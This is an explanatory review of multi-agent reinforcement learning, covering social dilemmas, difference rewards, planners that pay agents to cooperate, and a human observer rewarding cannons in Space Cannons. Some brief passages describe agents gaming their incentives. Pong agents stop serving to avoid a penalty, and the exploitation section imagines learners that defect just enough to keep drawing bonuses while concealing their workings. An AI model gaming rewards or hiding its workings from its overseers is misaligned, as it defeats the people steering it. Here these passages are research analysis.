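# Teaching groups of reinforcement learning agents to cooperate through human feedback

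## Learning agents, shared goals and human feedback

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn at the same time by trial and error from rewards in a shared environment. Researchers have used it to train agents that play video games, control teams of robots and route traffic in computer networks. What an agent learns depends on its own reward and on the other agents' behaviour, and agents that each learn to earn high rewards can still do badly as a group. They may fight over a resource when there is enough for everyone, or crowd onto the same road. Human feedback is one way to correct this. A person watches the agents and rewards, criticises, compares or overrides their behaviour to steer training toward a goal that the people responsible have set for the whole system.

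The case of a single agent supplies the vocabulary. An agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action; the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is simply a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes is its policy. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counted for less, and learning means changing the policy so that the expected return goes up. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and after every step shifts that estimate a little toward what has just happened:

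Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ the new state, α the size of the shift, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. With one agent and a finite number of states and actions, these estimates converge to the correct values under fairly mild conditions on α (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*).

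### Several learners in one environment

The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each of N agents, and a transition function P(s′ | s, **a**), which gives the probability of the next state s′ from the current state s and the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, a_N), that is, the list of what all the agents do at that moment. Each agent i has a reward function of its own, rᵢ(s, **a**). Its expected return from the starting state s₀ is

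Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(s₀, **a**₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, **a**₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, **a**₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over chance in the environment and in the agents' policies. The joint action appears in every term, so agent 1 can follow exactly the same policy on two occasions and get a different return because agent 2 has changed. In many versions of the game each agent also sees only part of the state.

The type of game depends on how the agents' reward functions relate to one another. If the functions are identical, the agents share a common reward and form a team whose difficulty is coordination. If the rewards always add up to zero, one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed-motive games fall between these two cases, with individual rewards that partly agree and partly conflict. Du and colleagues use football to illustrate how mixed motives differ from a common reward. Players who care only about winning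 will pass to whoever has the better shot, but if each player also earns a bonus for his own goals, he may shoot when he should have passed.

Some mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, in which each agent has a reason to act selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. When two agents can each cooperate or defect, four payoffs determine whether the game is a social dilemma. Each agent gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R (a motive of greed) or P > S (a motive of fear) holds. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, has both motives. Whatever the other agent does, each agent gets 1 more by defecting, so both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium (a set of policies from which no agent can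 gain by changing its own policy alone), even though each agent would get 3 if both cooperated.

### Gathering and Pong

In the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation is a single move, but agents in a Markov game have to learn from scratch what cooperative behaviour consists of, as Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collective cooperative intelligence*. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied what agents learn under these conditions when each pursues its own reward. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a set number of frames. An agent can also fire a beam in the direction it faces, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Hits earn no reward, so the only reason to fire is to stop the other agent from collecting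 apples while it is gone.

Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that supplies the estimates Q, and treated the other agent as part of the scenery. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out, and after 40 million steps of training they measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. Where apples were scarce, or a hit removed the rival for a long time, the agents had become highly aggressive. Where apples were plentiful they mostly left each other alone. (The measure counts shots and not hits, so it captures a tendency to attack rather than the damage done.)

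To test whether this was a dilemma in the strict sense, Leibo and colleagues treated policies trained with plentiful apples as cooperators and policies trained with scarce apples as defectors. They paired the policies in every combination and calculated R, P, S and T from the rewards. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed is easy to see. The fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never has them to itself.

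Agents with larger networks fired more, apparently because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents that discounted the future less also fired more, since the benefit of removing a rival arrives late. In a second game, Wolfpack, two hunters earn more by catching their prey together. Cooperating was harder to learn than hunting alone in this game, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. The 2017 networks were tiny by present standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses Gathering to test policies that language models write.

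Leibo and colleagues varied the environment, while Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) varied the reward in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*. They trained two deep Q-networks on the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The player who let the ball past always received −1, and the player who scored received ρ, which the researchers set at values from +1 down to −1. At ρ = +1 the game is ordinary Pong, with opposed rewards. At ρ = −1 both players receive −1 whenever either lets the ball past, so they have a common reward.

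The behaviour changed accordingly, but abruptly. The 2015 preprint of *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, reported an average of 7.15 paddle hits per point at ρ = +1 and 654.66 at ρ = −1. The spread at ρ = −1 (±542.67) was nearly as large as the average because the partners sometimes kept the ball going indefinitely by both moving to the upper edge of the field and passing it horizontally. Rallies still averaged only 6.20 hits at ρ = −0.5 and became much longer only at −0.75. The published version, which rescaled the rewards so that the training signal was equally strong in every setting, reported the same abrupt change. Its explanation is that an endless rally would have been best for both players at any negative ρ, but as long as the penalty for scoring is smaller than the penalty for conceding, two players who cannot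 yet sustain a rally do better by competing for the smaller penalty. A reward that favours cooperation may therefore have no visible effect until it is strong enough.

As a side effect, the agents stopped serving at every ρ of zero or below, and the ball came back into play only through the random actions built into the training method. The researchers had penalised lost balls to encourage long rallies, but agents could also avoid the penalty by not serving. In both experiments, the researchers fixed the reward rule beforehand, and no person gave the agents feedback while they learned.

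### A goal for the whole system

Let G be the system-wide goal, a function that rates what the whole group has done, as distinct from the reward of any one agent. For G, Du and colleagues list the sum of all agents' rewards, the reward of the worst-off agent, and measures of inequality that can accompany either. The choice matters because a policy that does well on the sum may do badly on the others. Once G is fixed, the designer still has to find private rewards that will bring about a high G if every agent pursues its own. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, put this problem at the centre of their work at NASA.

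Selfish agents can fail badly even when G is just the sum of their private rewards. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) describes a road network with six drivers in which a new connecting road raises the cost of every driver's journey from 83 to 92. The drivers' routes now overlap on congested stretches, and no driver can lower their own cost by switching routes alone.

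Suppose that three delivery robots, A, B and C, each choose between a main road and a side road. On the main road, each robot's penalty is twice the number of robots there, so 2, 4 or 6. On the side road, the penalty is always 7. G is minus the total penalty. A robot's own penalty is lower on the main road whatever the others choose, so three selfish robots all take it and G is −18. If one robot took the side road, its penalty would rise from 6 to 7, but G would be −15, the best possible result. If the robots took turns on the side road, each would have an average penalty of only 5.

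The obvious fix is to give every robot G as its reward. Their interests then coincide, but no robot can tell what it contributed. Suppose all three have been using the main road and A tries the side road, which is the right move as long as B and C stay put. If B and C also try the side road in that round, G drops from −18 to −21, and A gets evidence against a good move. This is the problem of credit assignment, or working out which agent's actions, and which moments, caused a group result. Many repetitions would average out the confusion with three robots, but with hundreds, the effect of one robot on G is lost among the effects of the rest. Du and colleagues also mention the "lazy agent", which contributes less and less because it receives the shared reward anyway.

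Wolpert and Tumer proposed to give each agent the difference it makes. The difference reward of agent i is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i)

where z is everything that all the agents did, and the second term is what G would have been with agent i's contribution taken out and the rest left as it was. (They called it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film.) For robot A the calculation comes out as follows.

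| B and C take | A takes | A's own cost | G | G without A | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both main | main | 6 | −18 | −8 | −10 |
| both main | side | 7 | −15 | −8 | −7 |
| one main, one side | main | 4 | −15 | −9 | −6 |
| one main, one side | side | 7 | −16 | −9 | −7 |
| both side | main | 2 | −16 | −14 | −2 |
| both side | side | 7 | −21 | −14 | −7 |

When B and C are both on the main road, moving to the side road raises A's difference reward from −10 to −7, a gain of 3, and G rises by 3 as well. The two also change by the same amount in the other two cases, and always will, because the term "G without A" does not depend on A's choice. A robot can therefore no longer improve its own score at the expense of the group. The difference reward is also less affected than G by what the other robots do. Taking the side road gives A a difference reward of −7 whatever the others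 choose, whereas G can be −15, −16 or −21. In simulated communication networks, Wolpert and Tumer found that the cost per packet was up to 32% higher when every router chose the lowest-cost path for its own traffic than when the routers learned from estimated difference rewards.

The method requires someone to evaluate G for a history that never took place, and to remove any later consequences of the agent's action from the calculation. Wolpert and Tumer used a rough estimate of these consequences. A human teacher who can tell whether the team did well has in effect rated G(z) but still lacks the second term. The method can also fail when the parts of a goal depend on one another. If a crate takes two robots to lift and both are elsewhere, the difference reward for going there alone is zero at best. Neither robot can improve G alone, so the pair may never discover the joint move that would.

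Later algorithms estimate an agent's contribution instead of calculating it from a known G. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) compares the estimated return of the joint action with the average over all the actions one agent might have taken, holding the others' actions fixed. The value decomposition network learns a separate estimate for each agent, with the estimates constrained to add up to the team's value. Du and colleagues class both as centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the algorithm can use all the agents' observations and actions during training, but each agent afterwards acts on its own observations.

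### Learning while the others learn

A's best choice depends on which roads B and C take, and B and C are learning too. While both use the main road, A should take the side road (−7 against −10). If B meanwhile reaches the same conclusion about itself and moves to the side road, the main road becomes the better choice for A (−6 against −7). A's earlier estimates were right when it formed them but are then wrong, although the roads have not changed.

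When several agents learn at once, each faces a non-stationary environment. In Q-learning, the reward r and the next state s′ both depend on what the other agents do, so the value toward which an agent adjusts its estimate changes whenever they change their policies. Tampuu and colleagues call this an "ever-moving target". The proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies, because it assumes an environment with fixed rules. Training against another learner can also help, however. Tampuu and colleagues' Pong player trained this way beat a player trained against the game's built-in opponent by an average of 21 to 2, since the latter had mostly learned to exploit one weakness of that opponent. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) used trained agents to produce more than 80 test scenarios, which was possible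 because one agent's behaviour is part of another's environment.

Human feedback on one agent can become outdated when other agents change their behavior. A teacher who praises A for taking the side road is right while B and C are on the main road. If the praise still shapes A's policy after B has moved, it pushes A toward a choice that is now worse for the group.

### Ways for a teacher to intervene

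Barfuss and colleagues note that an outside authority can resolve a social dilemma by rewarding and penalizing what the parties do, as governments do with taxes and subsidies. A teacher, meaning a person or program that gives agents feedback during training, can play a similar role by changing the agents' incentives or by more direct means. In many experiments, the teacher is simulated by a program such as a scoring rule or a language model. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but a scoring rule does not get tired or overlook events on the screen as a person might, so results with simulated teachers need to be confirmed with people.

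A teacher can give feedback in several ways. Evaluative feedback expresses approval or disapproval of what the agents have just done. It can replace the environment's reward or be added to it; adding it is called reward shaping. A commentator watches the agents and gives judgments or advice in words, which a program must translate into a form the learning algorithm can use. In an override, the teacher temporarily replaces the action an agent would have chosen. In a comparison, the teacher judges which of two recorded stretches of behaviour is better, and a reward model fitted to many such judgments supplies the reward. When people want different things from the system, they can vote on the shared goal.

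These channels differ in how much they help with credit assignment. A person making a remark can name the robot that blocked the corridor, and an override applies to one agent at one moment. A thumbs-up for the whole team, or a preference for one recording of the team over another, does not identify which agents were responsible, so the learning algorithm has to infer this.

*Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* (Mattson, 2026) reports that research on demonstrations, corrections and preferences has mainly dealt with single agents and has "yet to be fully extended" to groups. This is a doctoral researcher's case for his own programme, not a systematic count, but the obstacles he lists are concrete. Combining the observations of all the robots scales poorly as robots are added. One person can hardly show several robots what to do at the same time, and many people find it difficult to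 steer even one robot efficiently. Mattson's own method, Round-Robin Behavior Cloning, avoids the need for simultaneous demonstrations by having the operator demonstrate for one robot at a time, in turn. By his account, it did more than three times as well as several other methods that rely on a single human. It accepts only demonstrations. When he wrote, Mattson was still planning to combine demonstrations with corrections and preferences, and to run a trial in which people would try to teach a robot team.

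## Paying agents to cooperate in a social dilemma

In Gathering, the supply of apples affected how often the agents fired at each other. The people responsible for a system can rarely make a scarce resource plentiful, but they may be able to change the agents' rewards. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, added a planner to the game, a learning program that watches the agents' actions and gives each agent an additional reward or punishment. Mechanism design is economists' term for setting rules that lead self-interested parties to a chosen outcome. The planner is a simulated teacher that gives evaluative feedback, and its system-wide goal is to maximize the sum of the agents' original rewards.

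Agent i learns from rᵢ + rᵢᵖ, the sum of its reward from the environment and its payment from the planner. If payments were unlimited, the planner could pay each agent the sum of the other agents' rewards. All agents would then have the same reward, which would create a credit assignment problem. Baumann and colleagues capped the payments and let the planner learn which ones to make.

### Anticipating the learners' next step

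The planner pays the agents for a round after they have acted, so the payment affects the group's welfare only in later rounds, through what the agents learn from it. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would have difficulty connecting the payment to this delayed effect. Baumann and colleagues therefore derived a rule that predicts the agents' next update.

Let θᵢ stand for the adjustable numbers in agent i's policy and θₚ for those in the planner's. Vᵢ is agent i's expected return from the environment, Vᵢᵖ is its expected return from the planner, and V is the sum of all the Vᵢ, without the payments. The symbol ∇ᵢ denotes the gradient with respect to θᵢ, the direction in which a small change in θᵢ raises a quantity fastest. The rule assumes that every agent takes a step of size ηᵢ along the gradient of its own total return:

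Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)

The planner maximises welfare as it will be after these steps. If the steps are small, that welfare is approximately

V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, …, θ_N + Δθ_N) ≈ V(θ₁, …, θ_N) + Σᵢ (Δθᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

To improve its payments, the planner needs the gradient of this expression with respect to θₚ, written ∇ₚ. The first term on the right does not depend on θₚ, because V leaves out the payments. The same is true of ∇ᵢV and of the part of Δθᵢ that comes from the environment's reward. Only the part of Δθᵢ that comes from the payments remains, which gives the planner's update rule:

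Δθₚ = ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

Here ∇ᵢV is the direction agent i would have to change in to help the group, and ∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ measures how changing the payments would redirect agent i's next step. The planner therefore strengthens payments that turn the agents toward what benefits the group. Baumann and colleagues adapted the idea from LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which an agent anticipates its opponent's update and uses it to its own advantage.

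### A bonus that must continue

Take the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 and 0 when only one agent defects). If agents 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂, agent 1's expected reward is

V₁ = 1 − p₁ + 3p₂

Cooperating thus always costs agent 1 exactly 1 and always gives agent 2 exactly 3. Welfare is V = 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂. Suppose that the planner has a single adjustable number, a bonus b for each act of cooperation, and that each agent has a single parameter θ, with p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ). The update rules then become

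Δθ₁ = η₁ (b − 1) p₁(1 − p₁)

Δb = 2ηₚ ( η₁[p₁(1 − p₁)]² + η₂[p₂(1 − p₂)]² )

The first equation (agent 2's is analogous) shows that agent 1 moves toward cooperation only if b is greater than 1. The second is always positive, so the planner keeps raising the bonus until it reaches the cap or a charge for spending stops it. But the planner's steps shrink rapidly as cooperation becomes rare, and are about 360 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.25. A planner introduced after the agents have settled into defection would therefore learn very slowly.

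With a bonus of b = 1.5, an agent earns 4.5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting if the other agent cooperates, and 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if the other defects. Both agents therefore learn to cooperate. If the planner then stops paying the bonus, each agent again gains 1 by defecting, because the underlying game has not changed. To sustain cooperation, the planner has to keep paying each agent a bonus above 1, which costs more than 2 per round for the pair.

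A penalty above 1 for defecting gives the agents the same incentive, and the planner seldom has to impose it once defection is rare. The planner of Baumann and colleagues first rewarded cooperation, then learned to stop the bonuses and rely on punishing defection once the agents were cooperating with high probability. The additional rewards fell toward zero, although the threat of punishment had to remain.

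### Switching the planner off

Baumann and colleagues tested their planner, a small neural network, on this Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games with the same payoffs for mutual cooperation (3) and mutual defection (1). In Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator 2, so an agent does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. In their Stag Hunt, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0, so an agent gains from defecting only if its partner defects. The agents started with a 25% probability of cooperating and played 4,000 episodes with the planner, whose payments were each limited to between −3 and 3. They then played another 4,000 episodes with the planner turned off. The table gives averages over ten runs.

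| Game | Measure | No planner | With planner | After switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Mutual cooperation | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| | Welfare (maximum 6) | 2.02 | 5.98 | 2.60 |
| Chicken | Mutual cooperation | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| | Welfare (maximum 6) | 5.44 | 6.00 | 5.73 |
| Stag Hunt | Mutual cooperation | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| | Welfare (maximum 6) | 2.00 | 5.96 | 5.99 |

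The planner made little difference to total welfare in Chicken. Without it, one agent usually defected and the other gave way, which already yields 5.5 in total but divides it unevenly. In the other two games, the planner nearly tripled welfare, but the improvement lasted only in the Stag Hunt. The planner also produced a high rate of cooperation in a ten-agent Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A bonus that can stop

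Consider a Stag Hunt with different payoffs. Hunting stag pays 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare pays 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 if the partner also hunts hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the expected rewards are

stag: 4q

hare: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Stag is the better choice when 4q > 2 + q, that is, when the probability q that the partner chooses stag is above 2/3. Below that, a learner gradually shifts to hare, which makes hare more attractive to its partner too. Two cautious agents therefore end up with 2 each instead of 4.

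A bonus b for hunting stag lowers the threshold to (2 − b)/3. If both agents start at q = 0.25, a bonus above 1.25 starts them moving toward stag, and the bonus they need shrinks as q rises. Once both are above 2/3, they need no bonus. At q = 0.7, for example, the expected payoff without a bonus is 2.8 for stag and 2.7 for hare. At q = 0.6, it is 2.4 for stag and 2.6 for hare, so the agents would move back toward hare if a planner removed the bonus at that point.

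Both agents have to pass the threshold, since each one's best choice depends on the other. If A hunts stag with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6, B should move toward stag but A should move toward hare. Ending the bonus because A looks reliable could therefore lose both. (In the version that Baumann and colleagues used, the threshold is 1/2, which explains why agents starting at 25% failed without the planner and stayed cooperative after it had carried them past that point.)

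### The cost of steering

Whether payments count as a loss depends on whose welfare is measured. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), payments between a principal and an agent cancel out in total welfare. The agent, a Q-learner, favoured a fast action whose pollution accumulated, and a simple subsidy raised average welfare significantly. Baumann and colleagues instead subtracted a small penalty for payments from the planner's objective. Over training, the planner paid out an average of 0.77 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.41 in Chicken and 0.45 in the Stag Hunt.

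They also tried a planner that could only move reward from one agent to the other. Mutual cooperation then reached 98.9% in Chicken and 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 69.2% in the Stag Hunt, where the standard deviation of 45.3 points suggests that most runs succeeded and a few failed outright. The researchers attribute the Stag Hunt result to the planner's inability to make mutual defection worse for both agents at once. But in their Stag Hunt, a transfer of just over 1 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent did, so the failed runs probably occurred because the planner had trouble finding the right transfer.

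*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) makes much weaker assumptions about the learners. It assumes only that they have no regret, meaning that each agent's average reward in the long run is about as high as any single fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. A mediator can pay the agents but not fine them. The paper proves that no fixed total budget is enough to steer the agents if the game lasts long enough. The temporary bonus in the Stag Hunt does not contradict this result, because it relies on learners that follow their gradients from a known starting point.

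The total budget can nevertheless grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average payment tends to zero. In games where players choose their moves once and simultaneously, the average falls as T^(−1/4), so ten thousand times as many rounds cut it to a tenth. This holds for steering agents to a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual stag hunting. It does not cover mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not an equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz had observed in 2004 that, without fines, only Nash equilibria can be secured with payments that end up at zero.

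Zhang and colleagues' method combines a small reward for the desired action with compensation when other players deviate. In the Stag Hunt example, suppose any agent that hunts stag alone is promised 2.5. Hunting stag then earns 4 if the other agent hunts stag and 2.5 if it hunts hare, while hunting hare earns 3 or 2. Stag is therefore always better, and once both agents hunt it, no compensation is due, so nobody has to decide when to stop the payments. The same promise fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It protects cooperators from exploitation, but defecting against a cooperator still earns 4 instead of 3.

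### Learners that exploit the payer

The planner's rule treats the agents as naive, meaning that each follows its current gradient without considering how the planner will react. A learner that anticipated the planner's reaction could exploit it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner gave bonuses while cooperation was rare and withdrew them once it was common. With a bonus of 1.5, mutual cooperation gives each agent 4.5 before the withdrawal and 3 afterwards, so an agent might profit from defecting just often enough to keep receiving bonuses. In a Stag Hunt, it could return to hunting hare whenever the bonuses stopped. Baumann and colleagues did not test such learners, but they note that agents may have reason to conceal their inner workings.

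A standard learner can easily exploit unconditional generosity. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) used the same Prisoner's Dilemma without a planner. They paired an agent that always favoured its partner's welfare with one trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The generous agent averaged a reward of 0.7 per round, while the PPO agent averaged 3.7.

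### What the planner must know

The high rates of cooperation in the table depended on the planner having the agents' policy parameters and the exact functions that give their expected returns. When it had to estimate the returns from recorded play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, while payments rose to 3.31 and 2.65 per round. Cooperation in the Stag Hunt still reached 96.0%, but with the largest payments, 4.89 per round. Baumann and colleagues proposed inferring hidden policies from the agents' actions but left testing this for later.

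Even with full information, the planner did not achieve full cooperation in a more complicated game. In his master's thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) applied it to the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move on a 3 × 3 grid. Picking up any coin earns 1, but picking up a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2, so two agents that pick up every coin earn zero on average. Over 250,000 episodes, the planner raised the average reward above zero by very different amounts across five runs. In one run, a learner ended well below zero. Baumann suggests that the planner may have paid for coins of any colour, which would favour whichever agent picked up more. He calls the results mixed and the training process brittle.

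Later planners get their information in other ways. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the planner uses a replica of each agent's update step and evaluates its incentives by having the updated policies play again. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), the planner has to learn the agents' costs from their responses while steering them. The agents, such as households scheduling their own electricity use, do not affect one another, so there is no dilemma to resolve. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the agents' costs do interact, and the planner sets incentives for a whole season at a time, using noisy observations of what the agents did in earlier seasons.

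A human teacher usually sees only the agents' behaviour, which limits what payments can do. Zhang and colleagues found that in games with several successive moves, a mediator that sees the moves but not the players' full strategies cannot always steer the players if the payment per round has a fixed cap, but can succeed if the cap grows with the number of rounds.

### Payments between agents

A fixed bonus also stops working when the stakes change. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma doubles, an agent gains 2 by defecting, so a bonus of 1.5 is too small. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) replaces the outside payer with DRIVE, a protocol in which agents adjust one another's rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average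 reward and sends back the difference. DRIVE then adds the difference to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's.

When one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this exchange swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 4. Cooperation is therefore better whatever the other agent does, even if all payoffs double. When there are several neighbours, the most exploited one determines the penalty.

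Altmann and colleagues ran DRIVE 20 times in each of several games while changing the scale of the rewards during training. One pattern, a fluctuating multiplier, was meant to resemble things such as irregular human feedback, but no people took part. Cooperation dipped when the multiplier came close to zero and then recovered. A rival method with fixed payments failed to maintain cooperation in most of these tests. However, DRIVE depends on honest reports, and a false one can penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong.

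### Cooperation from an agent's own rewards

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) encourages cooperation without paying agents. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. These estimates feed a social preference, such as an aversion to inequality, so the agent doesn't need access to the others' actual rewards. In the game Escape Room, three of five agents must each take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Ordinary PPO agents never learned to pull the lever, while the best versions of the new method reached the maximum total reward of 17.

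The results also depend heavily on the choice of system-wide goal. In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. The largest harvest, 1,530 apples, came from agents that saw one another's true rewards and valued the others' gains. Two of the five agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that used estimated rewards and were averse to inequality collected about 12% less but shared both the apples and the work almost equally. This approach failed when each agent could see only part of the map. In a third game, Commons Harvest, agents with access to true rewards produced more than those with estimated rewards.

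Morri and colleagues also started from an agent's own rewards, but they made its cooperation conditional. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to each possible action and estimates how much it would value the resulting outcome if it were in the partner's place. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own expected return and a hostile policy by subtracting it. When the partner's behaviour has fallen far enough short of cooperation, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a set number of steps and then cooperates again. Morri and colleagues adapted this switching rule from Lerer and Peysakhovich's *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), in which agents begin by cooperating, respond to exploitation and later forgive.

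A PPO learner that would otherwise defect learned to cooperate when paired with this agent. Total welfare in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma was 5.99 out of 6, compared with 2 for two PPO agents. The partner's retaliation thus served the same purpose as a planner's standing penalty. The method so far handles only two players, and it helped less when the main difficulty was coordination. In a small version of Clean Up, average welfare was 14 for two PPO agents, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the unconditionally generous one, with considerable overlap between runs.

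Retaliation can also emerge from training. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents trained against varied partners learned to adapt to a partner within a single episode. This made them vulnerable to extortion, and the mutual pressure led them to cooperate.

### The missing human teacher

Programs supplied the incentives in all these experiments. A search of one preprint archive found no experiments in which real people gave feedback to learning agents in a social dilemma, though a wider search might find some. Related studies give people other roles. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), people played Clean Up themselves. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), which trains a planner to allocate a shared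 resource, cites earlier systems that increased cooperation in human groups by changing who was connected to whom. Those systems influence how people behave, as does a planner trained on people's votes.

Human judgment would fit most naturally into the method in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026). The method records two agents harvesting a shared apple tree, uses a formula to rank the recordings by how well the pair withstood disruptions, and fits a reward function to the ranking. The formula scores consumption, remaining apples, inequality and the time between meals, then combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which penalises weakness in any one of them. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 give 0.57, while their ordinary average is 0.81. Agents that learned from a mixture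 of individual and collective rewards exhausted the apples less often. People could rank the same recordings, but whether they would weigh the four aspects consistently is untested.

A person could also run the bonus in the worked Stag Hunt without knowing anything about gradients, by counting how often each agent hunts stag over many rounds. An agent that hunts stag with probability 0.6 is still below the threshold of 2/3, but it has a 1 in 4 chance of hunting stag at least 14 times in 20 rounds. A teacher who stopped the bonus after seeing 14 stag hunts in 20 rounds would therefore often stop too early. Over 100 rounds, the same agent has only about a 1 in 40 chance of hunting stag 70 or more times.

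## A human observer rewarding joint play in Space Cannons

In *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations* (2022), Verma and Acar gave a person much the same job as the planner in the social dilemma experiments. Their game, Space Cannons, has two cannons at the bottom of the screen and spaceships that descend from the top. A volunteer watched two agents learn the game and pressed a key on seeing them cooperate. Each press added 1 to the reward the agents learned from.

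Two independent deep Q-networks control the cannons. Each receives the last four frames of the game as input and can turn its cannon up to 65 degrees to either side. The cannons fire continuously, so the agents only have to learn where to aim. A new ship appears at a random place every three seconds, and the agents receive a penalty if it reaches the bottom. The game ends when 30 ships have reached the bottom. A ship can take 160 hits, which is more than one cannon can usually deliver in time, so the agents need to aim at the same ship.

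The agents earn their reward when they destroy a ship. If agent i scored hᵢ of the 160 hits, its contribution is cᵢ = hᵢ/160 and its reward is

rᵢ = 20 (1 − |c₁ − c₂|) cᵢ

| Hits by agent 1 | Hits by agent 2 | 1 minus the gap | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.75 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| 120 | 40 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

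An agent that takes more than half of the hits lowers its own reward as well as its partner's, so Space Cannons is a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma. The formula also sets a system-wide goal in which sharing the work counts as much as stopping the ships. A pair that destroys two ships with a 120–40 split earns no more than a pair that destroys one ship evenly. The observer could see whether both cannons were aiming at one ship but could hardly have counted the hits, so the key presses probably rewarded joint aiming more than equal contributions.

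### Sixty games of feedback

Verma and Acar trained one pair of agents for 150 games without human input, as a baseline. In the feedback experiment, the observer watched the first 60 games. The researchers saved the agents' networks after every tenth game and later continued training from each saved copy without the observer. This gave them agents with 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 games of feedback from a single sequence of games.

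Feedback during only the first 10 or 20 games made little difference. With feedback during the first 30 or more, the agents earned more than the baseline pair, and with 60 their average reward was almost twice the baseline's. Verma and Acar do not say whether this average includes the points the observer awarded. Including them would inflate the average during the first 60 games but not afterwards.

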